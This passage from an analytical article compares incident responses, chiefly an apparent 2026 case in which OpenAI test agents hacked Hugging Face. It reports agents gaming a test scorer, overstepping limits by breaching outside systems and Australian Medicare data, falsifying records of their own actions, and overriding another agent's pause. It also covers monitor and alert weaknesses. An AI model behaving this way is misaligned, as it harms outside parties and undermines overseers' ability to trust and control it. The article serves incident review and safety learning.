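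OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after the July 19 alert to start shutting down the tests. During that time, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines. Four days later, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but on July 29 they shut down another version they had since identified. A timed drill in which engineers had to stop every copy of one model could have revealed this problem in advance.

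OpenAI says teams from across the company took part and reported regularly to executives. It does not say who was in command. Its plan to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart suggests that these decisions lacked clear owners.

### What the outside investigators read

OpenAI and the investigators published their findings on August 26. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another independent research organization, wrote the outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

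The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a sample that would be a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part. For the third visit, it added transcripts chosen by whether the agent had used the main message board, and the researchers substantially revised their report.

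To check how complete their records were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main board, so the counts are based on fairly complete records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and roughly 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

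The interpretation is less certain than the counts. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the reading also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the researchers, though they saw no specific case of this.

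METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report reconciles them. The discrepancy matters because reviewers can rely on a command log only if the agent cannot alter it.

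### Motives and authority among the agents

The finding about the agents' motive may be the most useful for preventing a repeat. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR thinks that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Redwood researcher Greenblatt notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, because they believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

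OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts much of this explanation and adds another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Hiding the answers more carefully would not help an agent with an impossible task. OpenAI now wants to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Blameless reviews are meant to produce this kind of fix, because it changes the conditions that made the wrong action attractive.

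The agents also developed a crude form of incident command. METR estimates that one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to coordinate. But they were poor judges of who had authority. One agent recognized that it should not harm an outside company and paused. Another then wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

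Some agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop a transfer of private data, but the others carried on. A refusal usually removed only the agent that refused, whereas a sailor's order to stop on a carrier deck halts the whole operation.

### Independence of the review

METR took no payment, and OpenAI provided more data each time the researchers returned. But OpenAI chose the period under review and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose the terms and state whether anything important was missing. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges considering whether its wording might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this affected some of its judgments.

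The questions agreed for the outside review of the agents left out the warnings in May, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, the company's response, and its planned repairs, so OpenAI reviewed its own incident management. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should also trace the behavior to its origins in training and judge whether the repairs would work.

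A LessWrong forum commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wants investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Companies would have to spend more time on investigations and disclose more, and some would resist. OpenAI's voluntary arrangement did produce a much fuller account than its first announcement, and METR's report differs from that announcement on a point as important as motive. But outsiders still have only OpenAI's version of how its staff handled the warnings.

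### The training pause and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. On August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to test the safeguards. The pause resembled a release freeze, with staff moved to security and safety work. OpenAI spoke of gathering more evidence of good behavior but did not publish a threshold, whereas a team under an error budget knows which number has to recover before releases resume.

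The more lasting change concerns alerts. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions in tests and reinforcement learning if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the on-call staff saw suspicious behavior and let the test go on. The practice then seems to have been to continue unless there was a reason to stop.

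False alarms could weaken this rule. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000, a test with 20,000 agents produces 20 false alarms, which could take ten hours to check at 30 minutes each. Tired staff may learn to dismiss alerts quickly, especially if a pause delays expensive research. OpenAI should track how often staff wrongly label an alert false.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the attack. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behavior, so this is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar problem. An alert also might not have been enough, since responders had received one on June 27.

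The company makes a similar case for the safeguards it gives customers but had not used in these tests. In early experiments, its standard instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers would have left seven, which could still be enough to cause a breach.

### Late notice to Australia

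OpenAI's review of its other tests and training runs found more breaches. On June 18, one of its agents had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly available address. OpenAI says no personal health records were involved.

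At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. That makes the delay worse, because nothing else had prompted the agency to check its systems.

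OpenAI had told Hugging Face the same day it found the connection, so it was capable of prompt notice. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack, and OpenAI needed its help to understand the credentials. An early message to Australia offered OpenAI no immediate benefit. OpenAI's published plan of August 26 already listed notifying affected parties among the decisions that needed a clear owner, yet the email went out 15 days later. In the food delivery outage, Lena could send updates without waiting for a diagnosis because communication was her job.

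OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. It has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, and is reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

### Comparing the two responses

| | Amazon | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Published no account of who noticed the outage or when | Connected its agents to the attack four days after the victim's disclosure |
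| Command | Published no details | Involved the whole company but named no commander; later promised rules on who may stop and restart work |
| Communication | Replied publicly to a newspaper report | Told Hugging Face the same day, but Australia 12 weeks after that breach |
| Review | Wrote an internal postmortem | Wrote its own report and admitted outside researchers on limited terms |
| Published lessons | Peer review and other safeguards | Detailed findings about the agents, with less about the staff's decisions |

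Amazon's account is shorter partly because its incident was smaller. An interruption to cost reports would not normally meet AWS's threshold for a public summary. But that threshold is unsuitable for learning about agents, because an agent that deletes an unimportant environment could later delete an important one if it has the same permissions, and engineers elsewhere could learn from the first case. OpenAI likewise published the warnings of May and June only after a serious attack.

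OpenAI now plans to escalate incidents based on what agents attempt, such as getting around a boundary or coordinating without permission, as well as how much harm they do. Amazon could similarly escalate any unexpected deletion by an agent. A regular count of attempts would show whether the behavior was becoming more common before it affected anyone outside the company, and neither company would have to publish every case.

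Both companies also had a similar weakness in how they identified their agents. Kiro acted with an engineer's permissions, and OpenAI had given many agents the same password for its software store. If each agent had its own identity, a company could grant it only the permissions its task requires. Responders could also see which agent had acted and cut off its access without disabling a person's account or stopping other agents.
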